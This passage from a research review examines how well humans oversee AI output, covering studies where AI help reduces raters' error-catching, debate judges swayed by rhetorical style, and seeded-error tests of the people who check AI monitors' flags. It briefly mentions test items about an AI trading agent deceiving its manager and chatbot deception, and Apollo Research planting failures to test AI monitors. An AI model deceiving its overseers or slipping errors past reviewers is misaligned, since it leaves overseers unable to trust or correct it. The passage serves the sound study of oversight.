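The participants in the first study couldn't look anything up. In the second, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 British freelancers to research 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers stated their probabilities, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and stated their probabilities again. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes without AI tools and stated their final probabilities. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

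People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching the web, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs.

For example, one question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed in a single word. GPT-4's answer explained the sentence piece by piece. Anyone who looked up the word for "funeral" would have found that GPT-4 was right about it, but that wouldn't have helped them choose between the options. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one that people confirm can make the conclusion look more reliable.

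The research helped on average. Among people without the list of questions, reading GPT-4's answer multiplied the average odds they gave to the right answer by about 1.5, and the web search multiplied them by another 2.2. Confidence rose more in right answers than in wrong ones, and most of the answers were right. But people's final accuracy was 74%, almost exactly the same as GPT-4's.

Ten other people answered the questions by searching the web without AI help. They averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 among people who saw GPT-4's answers but not the list. Two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. This difference in spread is roughly what one would expect if most people who saw GPT-4's answer went along with it, because that would help people who are weak at research and hold back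 those who are strong. But the group was very small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

The list of research questions didn't help. People who received it scored 73%, and in the first wave they did slightly but significantly worse than those without it. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to be useful. People with the list gained less confidence in GPT-4's right answers than people without it, but just as much in its wrong ones. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's limits may have reacted similarly, becoming more cautious without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

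### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest a simpler explanation for the questions that tested factual knowledge. People may have answered a question themselves when they knew the answer, and otherwise accepted what the model told them. If $m$ is the model's accuracy and $e$ is the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong, this strategy gives

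$$\text{team accuracy} = m + e .$$

Suppose there are 100 questions with four options each, and the model gets 60 right. The person knows 30 of the answers, including 12 that the model gets wrong. By guessing the rest, the person would get about 48 right alone. If the person instead uses the model's answers for the rest, they get 72 right, more than either would alone. The person has caught 12 of the model's 40 errors without examining any of its reasoning.

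The benefit of this apparent oversight shrinks as models improve. If a better model gets 95 questions right and misses only one of the 30 that the person knows, the team gets 96. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the person adds nothing, even though they still decide which answer to submit.

The strategy also depends on people knowing when they are right, and the same overconfidence lowers the team's score more when the model is better. Suppose the person feels equally sure about ten other questions but gets only five right. The first model would have got about six right, so the team loses about one point by using the person's answers. The second model would have got nine or ten right, so the team loses four or five points and does worse than the model alone.

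The evidence that people used this strategy comes from the length of their conversations. On the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had been the main reason for success, one might expect longer conversations to produce right answers more often.

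But hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the numbers don't show that long conversations were useless. Bowman's experiment also included questions about long texts. On these, the length of the conversation made no difference, and people with the model still did better than the model alone. That result is hard to explain by people knowing facts that the model lacked. The best support for the reanalysis may be Recchia's own first study, which used topics that few participants knew. They could contribute little from memory, and people with the model did worse than the model alone.

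If this explanation is right, the teams succeeded because of their domain expertise, and an overseer who knows a lot about AI but little about the subject could not contribute in the same way.

### How an average can hide lost error-catching

Overall accuracy can stay level while people catch far fewer of a model's errors, as the study by Shi and colleagues shows most clearly. Its 3,957 items included questions about whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, and whether statements about other cultures were true.

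Some raters worked alone, and others had help from one of two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each. Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about, which the raters could change. The table shows how often the majority view of three raters was right, with items grouped by whether the assisting model had answered them correctly on its own. The figures for items the model got right are derived from the published results.

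| | Alone | With Sonnet's candidates | Alone | With Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items the model got right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

The change in overall accuracy is an average of two opposite changes, weighted by how often the model is right. If $a$ is the model's accuracy,

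$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = a\,\Delta_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}} .$$

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items. Its help raised raters' accuracy by 7.3 points on those items and lowered it by 16.1 points on the rest, so the average change was $0.653 \times 7.3 - 0.347 \times 16.1 = -0.8$ points. Gemini was right on 63.4% of the items, and the average change with its help was $0.634 \times 11.5 - 0.366 \times 14.4 = +2.0$ points. Out of every 1,000 items, Sonnet got 347 wrong. Raters working alone corrected 127 of these errors, while raters with Sonnet's help corrected 71. These 56 lost corrections barely lower the average because Sonnet's help also produced 48 more right answers on the items it got right.

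Overall accuracy would be even more misleading with a better model. If Sonnet were right 95% of the time and its help had the same effects on each kind of item, overall accuracy would rise by 6 points. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would consider the help a clear success, even though its raters would catch little more than half as many of the model's errors as before.

The gain on items the model got right is still useful because raters less often replace a right answer with a wrong one. How much weight each effect deserves depends on the task. In a safety check, a missed error can do much more harm than a false alarm. Raters working alone misjudged 10.3% of detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, compared with 18.8% with Sonnet's help and 15.1% with Gemini's.

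These comparisons are observational, so some differences may reflect who took part. Only 11 people judged the household tasks without help, so one or two careful or careless raters could have shifted that result noticeably. But across all eight datasets, individual raters show the same pattern as the majority votes. With either kind of help, they were 11 to 13 points less accurate on items the model got wrong and 11 to 18 points more accurate on the rest. Generally better or worse raters would have been more accurate on both sets of items or less accurate on both.

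In one dataset, the researchers had accidentally included old ratings in the unaided condition, giving it about seven votes per question instead of three. A larger group's majority vote is usually more accurate, so the unaided condition looked more accurate than it was until they removed those ratings.

### Why the help misled raters

Sonnet's list of candidates often contained the right answer, but this rarely helped when Sonnet ranked a different one first. In such cases, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time in the deception dataset, and 16% of the time in a dataset about which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. Both datasets allow only two answers, so picking at random would have been right about half the time. The raters couldn't see which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so its ranking can't have influenced them directly. They may have found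 the reasons for the wrong answer more convincing, or independently made the same mistake as Sonnet.

Gemini's smaller questions were meant to leave the difficult parts to people, but Gemini filled in 96% of the answers on the cultural questions, so raters mostly reviewed its work instead of adding their own.

Splitting up a task can also create new errors. One item asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a certain number of years after those of two other people. Gemini found the right director when working alone. But its smaller questions led three raters to start from three different people, and each arrived at a different wrong director. One of the three raters who worked without help found the right one. The researchers picked this example because the help had an unusually large effect, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

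Shi and colleagues also found that unaided people's errors overlapped less with those of either model than the two models' errors overlapped with each other. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though Gemini was more accurate than people overall. A slightly less accurate second reviewer can therefore be the better choice if their mistakes differ from the first reviewer's.

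### Did confidence show which verdicts to doubt?

Raters who answered Gemini's smaller questions were more confident than those who worked alone, just as access to a chatbot raised the confidence of members of the public who were solving puzzles. Some of the raters' extra confidence was justified, since they were also slightly more accurate overall. Whether they became overconfident depends on how sure they were about the items that Gemini got wrong, where their accuracy dropped by 14 points.

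Extra confidence can do harm when an organisation uses it to decide whose answer to accept. The researchers tested a rule that accepted the rater's answer if the rater was more confident than the model and otherwise accepted the model's, after adjusting both for how often their confidence had been justified in the past. Under this rule, raters who had Gemini's help had their answers accepted more often than unaided raters did. The final answers were 0.5 points less accurate than with unaided raters, though the interval (−1.7 to +0.6) includes zero. So the help made raters slightly more accurate but did not make them more useful as a check on the model.

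Other rules did little better, though someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided raters would have got 78.0% of the items right, nearly 13 points more than Sonnet alone. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and kinds of help, even the best rule for each combination, picked after seeing the results, did on average 0.3 points worse than always using either Sonnet or the raters, whichever was more accurate.

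But low confidence was a useful warning in at least one case. Raters had to decide whether an AI trading agent had deceived its manager in a report. Three unaided raters correctly said no, with confidence of 75%, 75% and 50%. Three others, who saw Sonnet's candidates, all wrongly said yes, with confidence of 50%, 25% and 50%. They evidently had doubts but accepted the more strongly argued answer. A second review of such verdicts would help only if the new reviewer hadn't also seen Sonnet's candidates.

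### Evidence without a verdict

Showing people the evidence an AI has found, but not its conclusion, may let them benefit from its help without copying its errors. Jain and colleagues tested this with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. They built an AI fact-checker that broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

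The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority view of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to people. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

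The researchers then tested what help to give people on the difficult sentences. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table covers the main versions.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | no detectable change | no detectable change |
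| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Verdict only | higher | no significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | higher | lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | lower |
| Two opposing arguments with verdicts | no detectable change | no detectable change |

People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with either its reasoning or its confidence. These versions helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so the two effects again largely cancelled out. Showing the verdict alone did not significantly reduce accuracy when the AI was wrong. But measured accuracy was still lower than the unaided group's, so this doesn't show that bare verdicts are safe.

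Evidence without a verdict was the only version that significantly improved accuracy on the difficult sentences as a whole, raising it to 73.3%. Jain and colleagues suggest that when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from a website, its reasoning is likely to mislead people, but a quotation from the site can still be useful. People who see only evidence also have to draw their own conclusion. Showing only evidence works best on sentences where the AI is unsure, because its conclusions about them are wrong more often than usual but its searches may still be good.

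The harm from verdicts with reasoning is better established than the benefit from evidence. The benefit had a p-value of 0.023, and a result at least that strong would turn up by chance nearly a fifth of the time when comparing nine kinds of help. A follow-up with 264 people seemed to confirm the benefit, but it compared them with unaided raters from the first round, and many of the follow-up raters had since had more practice. With evidence, their majority view was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, and combining it with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy overall.

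Practice turned out to matter a good deal. In a later round with the same pool of raters, individual people working alone got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first round. Evidence no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences. Showing people everything, including the verdict and confidence, reduced their odds of a right answer by about 27% compared with no help. Skilled raters have more to lose by following an unreliable AI, and their practice evidently didn't stop them from doing so. (Some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out instead of from learning.)

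Raters who improve may be better off without help that used to be useful. An organisation should therefore regularly have some of its raters judge the same kind of material without help, rather than test a form of help once and assume that it will keep working.

### Judges of AI debates

Debate is meant to correct one-sided help by having a second model attack the first model's arguments. In Recchia's first study, seeing arguments for both answers seemed to help people catch errors. In the fact-checking experiment, two opposing arguments made no difference, perhaps because they were so long that people ignored them. Another worry is that judges may reward a persuasive style.

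Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge a debate between two AI models about who had committed the crime in a detective story. The judges did not read the story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon or extra length, or to make the judge fixate on an early piece of information. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

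These changes shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 14.2), though none of the four techniques had a significant effect on its own. The result shows that style can sway a judge even when the opponent has a chance to reply. However, the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average doesn't measure how much style matters in ordinary debates.

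Judges who correctly identified the rewritten side were less likely to vote for it (48%, compared with 63% of the others). Noticing a manipulative style might protect people, in which case training could help. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who have just voted against one side may be quicker to call its arguments biased.

Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%, compared with 41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but they used only four stories and kept the order the same within each one. The comparison is between two stories and two others, which may have been harder to solve.

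The judges also rated their confidence and described their experience with debating, judging debates and solving detective puzzles. The main analysis doesn't use these answers, but the researchers have released them, so anyone could check whether experienced judges were less swayed by the rewritten speeches or only more confident in their verdicts.

### Would people who know AI do better?

These studies recorded little about people's backgrounds and almost nothing about their familiarity with AI. The raters in the study by Shi and colleagues all came from a pool of people who do AI-related tasks, and they still caught fewer errors when they had help, so such experience evidently doesn't prevent that effect. But the researchers report no measure of how much each rater knew about AI or used it. They stored the raters' recruitment identifiers with the ratings, so they could perhaps still send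 everyone a short questionnaire and an objective test of AI literacy. Comparing the results with how many of the models' errors each rater caught would be a cheap first check on whether familiarity matters.

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues asked participants about their education, English, and experience in medicine, law and invented languages, but not about their AI use. None of the three kinds of experience predicted how much probability people gave to the right answers. This is weak evidence that domain expertise doesn't help, because only 16 of 116 people had medical experience, 10 had legal experience and 3 had learned an invented language. The researchers also tested for an effect across all the questions, although medical experience could help only with those about surgery.

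In their main comparisons, Jain and colleagues varied the help participants received, and later how much they had practiced fact-checking. Such practice is closer to domain expertise than to knowledge of AI. The background questions that Liu and colleagues list don't cover AI use either.

There are nevertheless reasons to think that familiarity could matter in these tasks. People who have seen a model do well many times may start with a higher opinion of it, and this affects how much evidence they need before they reject an answer. Suppose a reviewer finds something odd that is five times as likely to appear in a wrong answer as in a right one. A reviewer who believes that the model is right 75% of the time should now put the chance that the answer is right at

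$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 5 \times 0.25} = 37.5\%$$

and reject it. One who believes that the model is right 95% of the time should put it at 79% and accept it. Both have reasoned correctly. The second reviewer makes a mistake only if the 95% comes from easier work than the case under review, as it might for someone who uses the model every day for routine tasks.

Familiarity could also weaken the common safeguard of hiding the model's answer until people have formed their own. Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators may be able to guess what a model would say, which could bias them before they see its answer. Someone who has used a model for hundreds of hours can probably guess its answer more often than a newcomer. If so, hiding the answer would protect the newcomer's judgment better than the heavy user's.

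## How to measure whether an overseer's confidence is warranted

An employer can check an overseer's confidence by planting known errors in the work they review and asking how sure they are of each verdict. Airports already do the first part. Their X-ray machines project pictures of weapons onto images of real bags, which gives screeners feedback and shows how many threats they detect, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

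AI companies do not appear to test their own reviewers this way. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose such tests for the people who review AI agents' work inside these companies. The team works at Apollo Research, which has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors by planting failures in records of agents' work. The team reports that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who check what the monitors flag.

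### A test with seeded errors

A basic version has five steps:

1. Collect items that the AI got right, and plant one error in each with a probability of 20%. Draw separately for each item, so that a reviewer who has found many errors can't infer that few remain.
2. Have the reviewer label each item sound or faulty and give a probability, from 50% to 100%, that the label is right.
3. At the end, ask how many faulty items they think they let through.
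4. Score the sound and faulty items separately.
5. Remove the planted errors before anyone uses the work.

Suppose Clara reviews 125 items, 25 of them faulty. She catches 10 of the 25, an error-catch rate of 40%, and wrongly rejects 10 of the 100 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. She passes the other 105 items, of which 90 (86%) are sound. If she was 95% sure of each pass, she was overconfident by 9 points. At that confidence, she would expect about 5 errors among the items she passed, but there were 15. If she estimates at the end that she missed only 3 errors, her overall estimate is even more optimistic than her confidence in the individual items.

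The most useful test of discrimination is whether Clara was less sure about the 15 faulty items she passed than about the 90 sound ones. If she was, her employer can send the passes she was least sure about to a second reviewer.

Clara doesn't know which items are faulty, so high confidence on those items alone wouldn't show that she is overconfident. The same applies to the programmers who missed silent defects. Scoring faulty and correct items separately shows where the mistakes are, but calibration has to be measured across both.

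Calibration also depends on how common errors are. If only 2% of Clara's everyday items were faulty and she reviewed them just as well, 98.7% of the items she passed would be sound, so her 95% confidence would be slightly too low. An employer can correct for this by giving sound items more weight in the calculation or by telling reviewers roughly how common errors are in the test.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, ran a similar test with 12 people who had teaching experience. The participants scored teaching videos, then saw an AI judge's scores and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points. Participants disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the 80 scores that were about right.

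Dong and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.77 for how well agreement ratings separated wrong AI scores from right ones. This does not measure whether people knew which of their own verdicts to doubt. The study also concludes that people often recognised a wrong AI score without revising their own. But participants had scored the videos before they saw the AI's scores, so keeping their own score may have been the right response.

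### Paying for honest probabilities

Reviewers may overstate their confidence to look competent or understate it to protect themselves. A *proper scoring rule* is a way of paying people under which they expect to earn most by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is one. If someone believes that a verdict has probability $p$ of being right but reports $q$, their expected penalty is

$$p\,(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 = p\,(1-p) + (q-p)^2 .$$

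The Brier score penalizes an overseer by the squared difference between their stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if their judgment is right and 0 if it is wrong. If they believe they are right with probability $p$ and report $q$, they expect a penalty of $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. They can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when $q = p$. Someone who is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

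Squaring the gap between the reported probability and the outcome is essential, because an unsquared penalty would reward exaggeration. Someone who believes the probability is 70% would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% but only 0.30 by reporting 100%. A single prize for the best score has a similar effect, because people who need to beat everyone else may do better by gambling on extreme answers.

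An employer who cares most about missed errors would do better to keep the score as it is and report the error-catch rate beside it than to count faulty items five times in the score. With that weighting, the score would no longer reward honest reports, because someone who saw a 20% chance that an item was faulty would do best by reporting 56%.

The rule also does little to discourage small misstatements, since someone who is 70% sure loses only 0.01 by saying 80%. And because it rewards people for reporting what they believe, someone who believes they miss nothing will still report too much confidence. They need feedback on their mistakes. Developers can use the same rules to train models, and *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites work that rewards language models this way to improve their calibration.

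### Are seeded errors like real ones?

A reviewer's catch rate depends on which errors the tester plants. In Dong and colleagues' study, people caught 29% of the planted errors when the AI's score was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which graded planted errors from subtle to blatant, found the same pattern in AI reviewers.

Testers can also overlook whole kinds of error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, made by deleting information. People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted patient messages. The physicians caught omissions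 about as often as objective errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each. A good test should include omissions, which are easy to plant.

Records of real errors provide a partial check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies log every defect in AI-generated work and whether someone found it during review, before the work went into use, or afterwards. If reviewers catch 60% of deliberately planted errors but only 30% of the real defects in the log, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot. Even the 30% may overstate how many real defects they catch, because the log leaves out defects that nobody has found yet.

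Another check is to have two people independently review the same real work. If the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 10 of those 20, the second person's catch rate is about 50%. This estimate also tends to be too high, since both will find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones.

### How the test changes the reviewer

People find a smaller share of targets, and raise fewer false alarms, when targets are rare (for example, in 2% of images instead of 50%), according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. A test in which a fifth of the items are faulty may therefore make reviewers look better at finding faults than they are at work, if faults are rarer there.

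Planted targets can also improve the performance they are meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens full of letters for a rare T or O. Adding searches with a known target made students more likely to find that letter in the ordinary searches. When every added target was the same letter, the students got no better at finding the other one. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common. If an employer keeps planting the same kind of bug, reviewers may therefore get good at finding that kind, and their catch rate may be a poor guide to how well they find other kinds.

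Reviewers who know how often errors are planted may adjust their effort to match, which could substantially change the share they catch. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checking financial summaries caught about a third of the planted errors when it could look up one figure, and all of them when it could look up nine. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate how well people detect errors in everyday work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

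It therefore makes sense to measure the everyday catch rate and calibration separately. Rare, unannounced errors planted in ordinary work can show the catch rate, while an announced test with a stated error rate can show calibration. But rare errors take a long time to add up. If 2% of items contain planted errors, a reviewer has to check 5,000 items to encounter 100 errors. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic review about 50 records of agents' work a week. If a tenth of these contained planted errors, the whole team would need 20 weeks to collect 100 results.

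Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting errors across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the people. This measures the whole system, but most errors may never reach a person. To measure the reviewers, the tester has to put some errors directly into the items they read.

### When nobody is sure of the right answer

Even experts disagree about what counts as an error in hard material. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether individual criticisms in reviews of research papers were correct. Their judgments matched on 85.8% of 908 criticisms, but they called most criticisms correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.28. If both scientists in a pair called criticisms wrong equally often, these figures imply that when one called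 a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about a third of the time.

Planting errors avoids some of this difficulty because the tester knows what they changed. But a supposedly sound item may contain an error the tester missed, and a reviewer who finds it will seem to have raised a false alarm. Someone should therefore recheck every apparent false alarm before scoring it.

Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 altered scores because experts had no clear consensus or needed knowledge from outside the video. This made the answer key more reliable but removed some of the hardest cases. They then repeated the scoring with five ways of setting the right answer, and the AUROC stayed at 0.77 or 0.78. That is reassuring, but people can agree and still be wrong. All 12 participants accepted a biology video that put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, an error the AI judge caught.

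Companies without an answer key can count how often colleagues overturn a reviewer's corrections. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, did this with the logs of 483 people who checked an AI system's bookkeeping. They divided reviewers who rarely changed their own decisions into two groups. Colleagues left 99.2% of the first group's corrections in place, but only 5.2% of the second group's. The second group still scored higher on a measure based on speed and consistency, so decisive behaviour is poor evidence of accuracy.

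The contrast between the groups is less dramatic than it looks, because Sinha and Pandey formed them by how many corrections survived. About 99% of all corrections survived. If these figures cover the same corrections, reviewer-client pairs in the second group averaged only about four corrections each, too few to judge anyone by. Survival was equally high among new and long-serving reviewers, which Sinha and Pandey take as evidence that people don't learn calibration on the job. But the survival rate had little room to rise, and it leaves out the AI errors that reviewers accepted.

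### Ratings that aren't probabilities

Many of the studies in earlier sections asked for confidence on a five-point scale. These ratings can measure discrimination, which depends only on their order, but not calibration. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time and always answers "4". If the scale runs in equal steps from 50% to 100%, a 4 means 87.5% and they are overconfident. If it runs from 0% to 100%, a 4 means 75% and they are underconfident.

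Bands of percentages are clearer but still coarse. Someone who says they got 81–100% of answers right may mean 82% or 100%, and people at the top of the scale have no room to overestimate further. Asking for a single percentage avoids both problems.

Discrimination, as measured by AUROC, is undefined for a person whose verdicts are all right or all wrong. *Designing Against Deskilling* used a test with only six questions and had to exclude about 300 of its 704 participants from this analysis. Such exclusions remove the best and worst reviewers, so the analysis can't show much about them.

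An employer comparing experts with novices can use the metacognitive efficiency ratio to correct for the difference in skill, but no published study appears to have applied the ratio to people who review AI output.

### Why subtracting scores can mislead

Overestimation is the guessed score minus the true score, so correlating it with the true score can make less able people look more overconfident even when ability has no effect on their guesses. If everyone guessed 16 out of 20, for example, low scorers would overestimate more.

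Luck produces the same pattern even when people know their own skill. Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, write a score as skill plus luck, $S = s + \varepsilon$, and a guess as skill plus overconfidence, $\hat S = s + o$. Subtracting gives

$$\hat S - S = o - \varepsilon .$$

Bad luck lowers a person's score and raises their overestimate of it by the same amount. Even if overconfidence is unrelated to skill, when luck accounts for half the variance in scores, each extra point scored will go with half a point less overestimation on average. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on reliance on AI, found that 73.0% of low scorers overestimated their performance, compared with 11.1% of high scorers. Some of that gap would have appeared even if both groups had known their own skill equally well.

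Feld and colleagues' remedy is a second test. Luck on one test should be unrelated to luck on the other, so the second score can stand in for skill:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat S - S,\; S_2)}{\mathrm{Cov}(S,\; S_2)} .$$

One study examined economics students' predictions of an exam grade and used their first-year average as a second score to correct the estimate. Less skilled students were still more overconfident after the correction, but the relationship was significantly weaker than without it.

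Familiarity with AI shouldn't affect luck, so this artefact alone can't explain a correlation between AI literacy and overestimation. The correlation is still ambiguous, because overestimation can rise when people guess higher or when they score lower. Researchers should report both guesses and scores, as Fernandes and colleagues did for the law school questions. *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation* subtracts scores from guesses, but also uses a model that includes them separately.

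Adjusting for test scores can create a false difference in overconfidence between groups. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that adjusting for a noisy measure often produces false positives. Suppose heavy AI users average 16 on a test and newcomers average 12, and luck accounts for half the variance within each group. A heavy user who scores 14 was probably unlucky and has a true level of about 15. A newcomer who scores 14 was probably lucky and has a true level of about 13. If both guess their true level, the heavy user will seem two points more overconfident "at equal ability", although both guesses are correct.

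A large survey of Canadian adults may contain this artefact. In an appendix, *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) models respondents' guesses about their performance on a skills assessment, given their measured skill, instead of subtracting one from the other. People with a university degree rated themselves higher than others with the same measured skill, which could mean that they were overconfident or that the assessment missed some of their ability. Using digital technology more at home made no detectable difference, and neither did working in an occupation more exposed to AI. The survey didn't ask about AI use, but the result doesn't support the idea that familiarity with technology in general inflates confidence.

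Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using two separate sets of items or by assigning familiarity at random. In a randomised experiment, luck averages out between the groups, so researchers can compare their average overestimates. They can also model confidence in each verdict and test whether it rises more with accuracy in some people than in others, as *Face matching and metacognition* did. It found that confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones in people with greater measured ability at matching faces.

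### How many errors and how many people?

A catch rate based on a few seeded errors is very imprecise. For a true rate $c$ and $n$ seeded errors, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{n}} .$$

| Seeded errors | Margin around a catch rate of 40% |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±19 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 369 | ±5 points |

A test with 25 errors is too short for an employer to distinguish a reviewer who catches 40% of errors from one who catches 55%. The employer can use it to estimate a team's average, but not to decide which reviewers to keep.

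To find out whether familiarity predicts overconfidence, a study needs many people. The correlation between self-rated technical understanding and overestimation was about 0.21 in the first law school experiment. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation $r$ if the number of people is about

$$N = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3 ,$$

which gives 176 for 0.21.

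Noise in each person's measured catch rate further increases the number of people a study needs. Suppose people's true catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.21 with AI literacy. A study would then need about 250 people if each met 25 seeded errors, or about 195 if each met 100. Using 250 people requires far fewer reviews in total, so a study of groups should recruit more people, whereas an employer assessing one person should seed more errors.

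### A study that could separate the explanations

No study has measured every kind of familiarity in the same people and randomly varied some of those kinds. Programmers would be good participants because researchers can plant bugs and check their answers by running the code.

Participants would first take an objective test of AI literacy, a self-rating questionnaire and a programming test. Researchers would measure their AI use from logs rather than from memory. Participants would also take a general-knowledge quiz and give a percentage confidence for each answer, which would show who is overconfident in general. *No Evidence for a Relationship Between Hair Testosterone Concentrations and 2D:4D Ratio* used a quiz like this, with questions such as how long a hen takes to incubate an egg. A first set of seeded errors would show what share each person catches and what share they think they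 catch.

The researchers would then randomly assign people to spend zero, two or eight weeks working with a coding agent they hadn't used before. The agent should be new to them because many developers now refuse to work without AI, as METR found. Separately, the researchers would randomly assign half the people to a course on how language models work and fail, and the other half to an equally long course on something else.

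Finally, everyone would review new work by the agent, containing kinds of error that were in neither the course nor the first set. They would also solve some problems unaided. Before the last part, the researchers would tell a random half of the participants how often the agent is wrong.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Some people rate everything highly | Self-rated AI literacy predicts overestimation only until the analysis accounts for overconfidence on the general-knowledge quiz |
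| People claim knowledge they lack | Overestimation is concentrated among people with high self-ratings and low AI literacy test scores |
| Knowledge of AI inflates confidence | The AI course raises people's estimates of their catch rate more than the rate itself |
| Use without feedback inflates confidence | After eight weeks with the agent, estimates have risen but catch rates have not |
| Use erodes skill | After eight weeks, estimates are unchanged but catch rates and unaided scores have fallen |
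| Users overrate the model | Users put the agent's error rate too low, and learning the true rate reduces their overestimation |
| A little familiarity is the riskiest | The two-week group overestimates more than both other groups |
| Domain expertise protects people | Better programmers catch more errors and overestimate less, however long they used the agent |

More than one of these could be true. The last row, on programming skill, would remain less certain than the rows on the course and the weeks of use, because researchers can't assign skill at random.

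For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.21 corresponds to a difference of 0.43 standard deviations, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 86 people per group. The three exposure groups would need about 260 people in total. If the study found no difference between two groups, the 95% interval would still extend about 0.3 standard deviations either way, so the result would not rule out a small effect. Testing whether the effect of exposure depends on programming skill would take roughly four times as many people, even if that interaction were as large as the effect of exposure.

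Each person would need about ten hours to review a set of 125 items, 25 of them with seeded errors, at five minutes per item. Two sets for 260 people would take about 5,400 hours. That is expensive for a university laboratory, but a company whose staff already review AI output could collect much of the data during their normal work.

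## Choosing and training raters, red-teamers and monitors

Until someone runs a study like that, employers have to choose overseers on weaker evidence, and the right choice depends on the job. A rater judges many ordinary outputs and needs to get most of them right. A red-teamer can succeed by finding one serious weakness, even after many failed attempts. A monitor has to stay alert through long stretches when nothing goes wrong.

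### Raters

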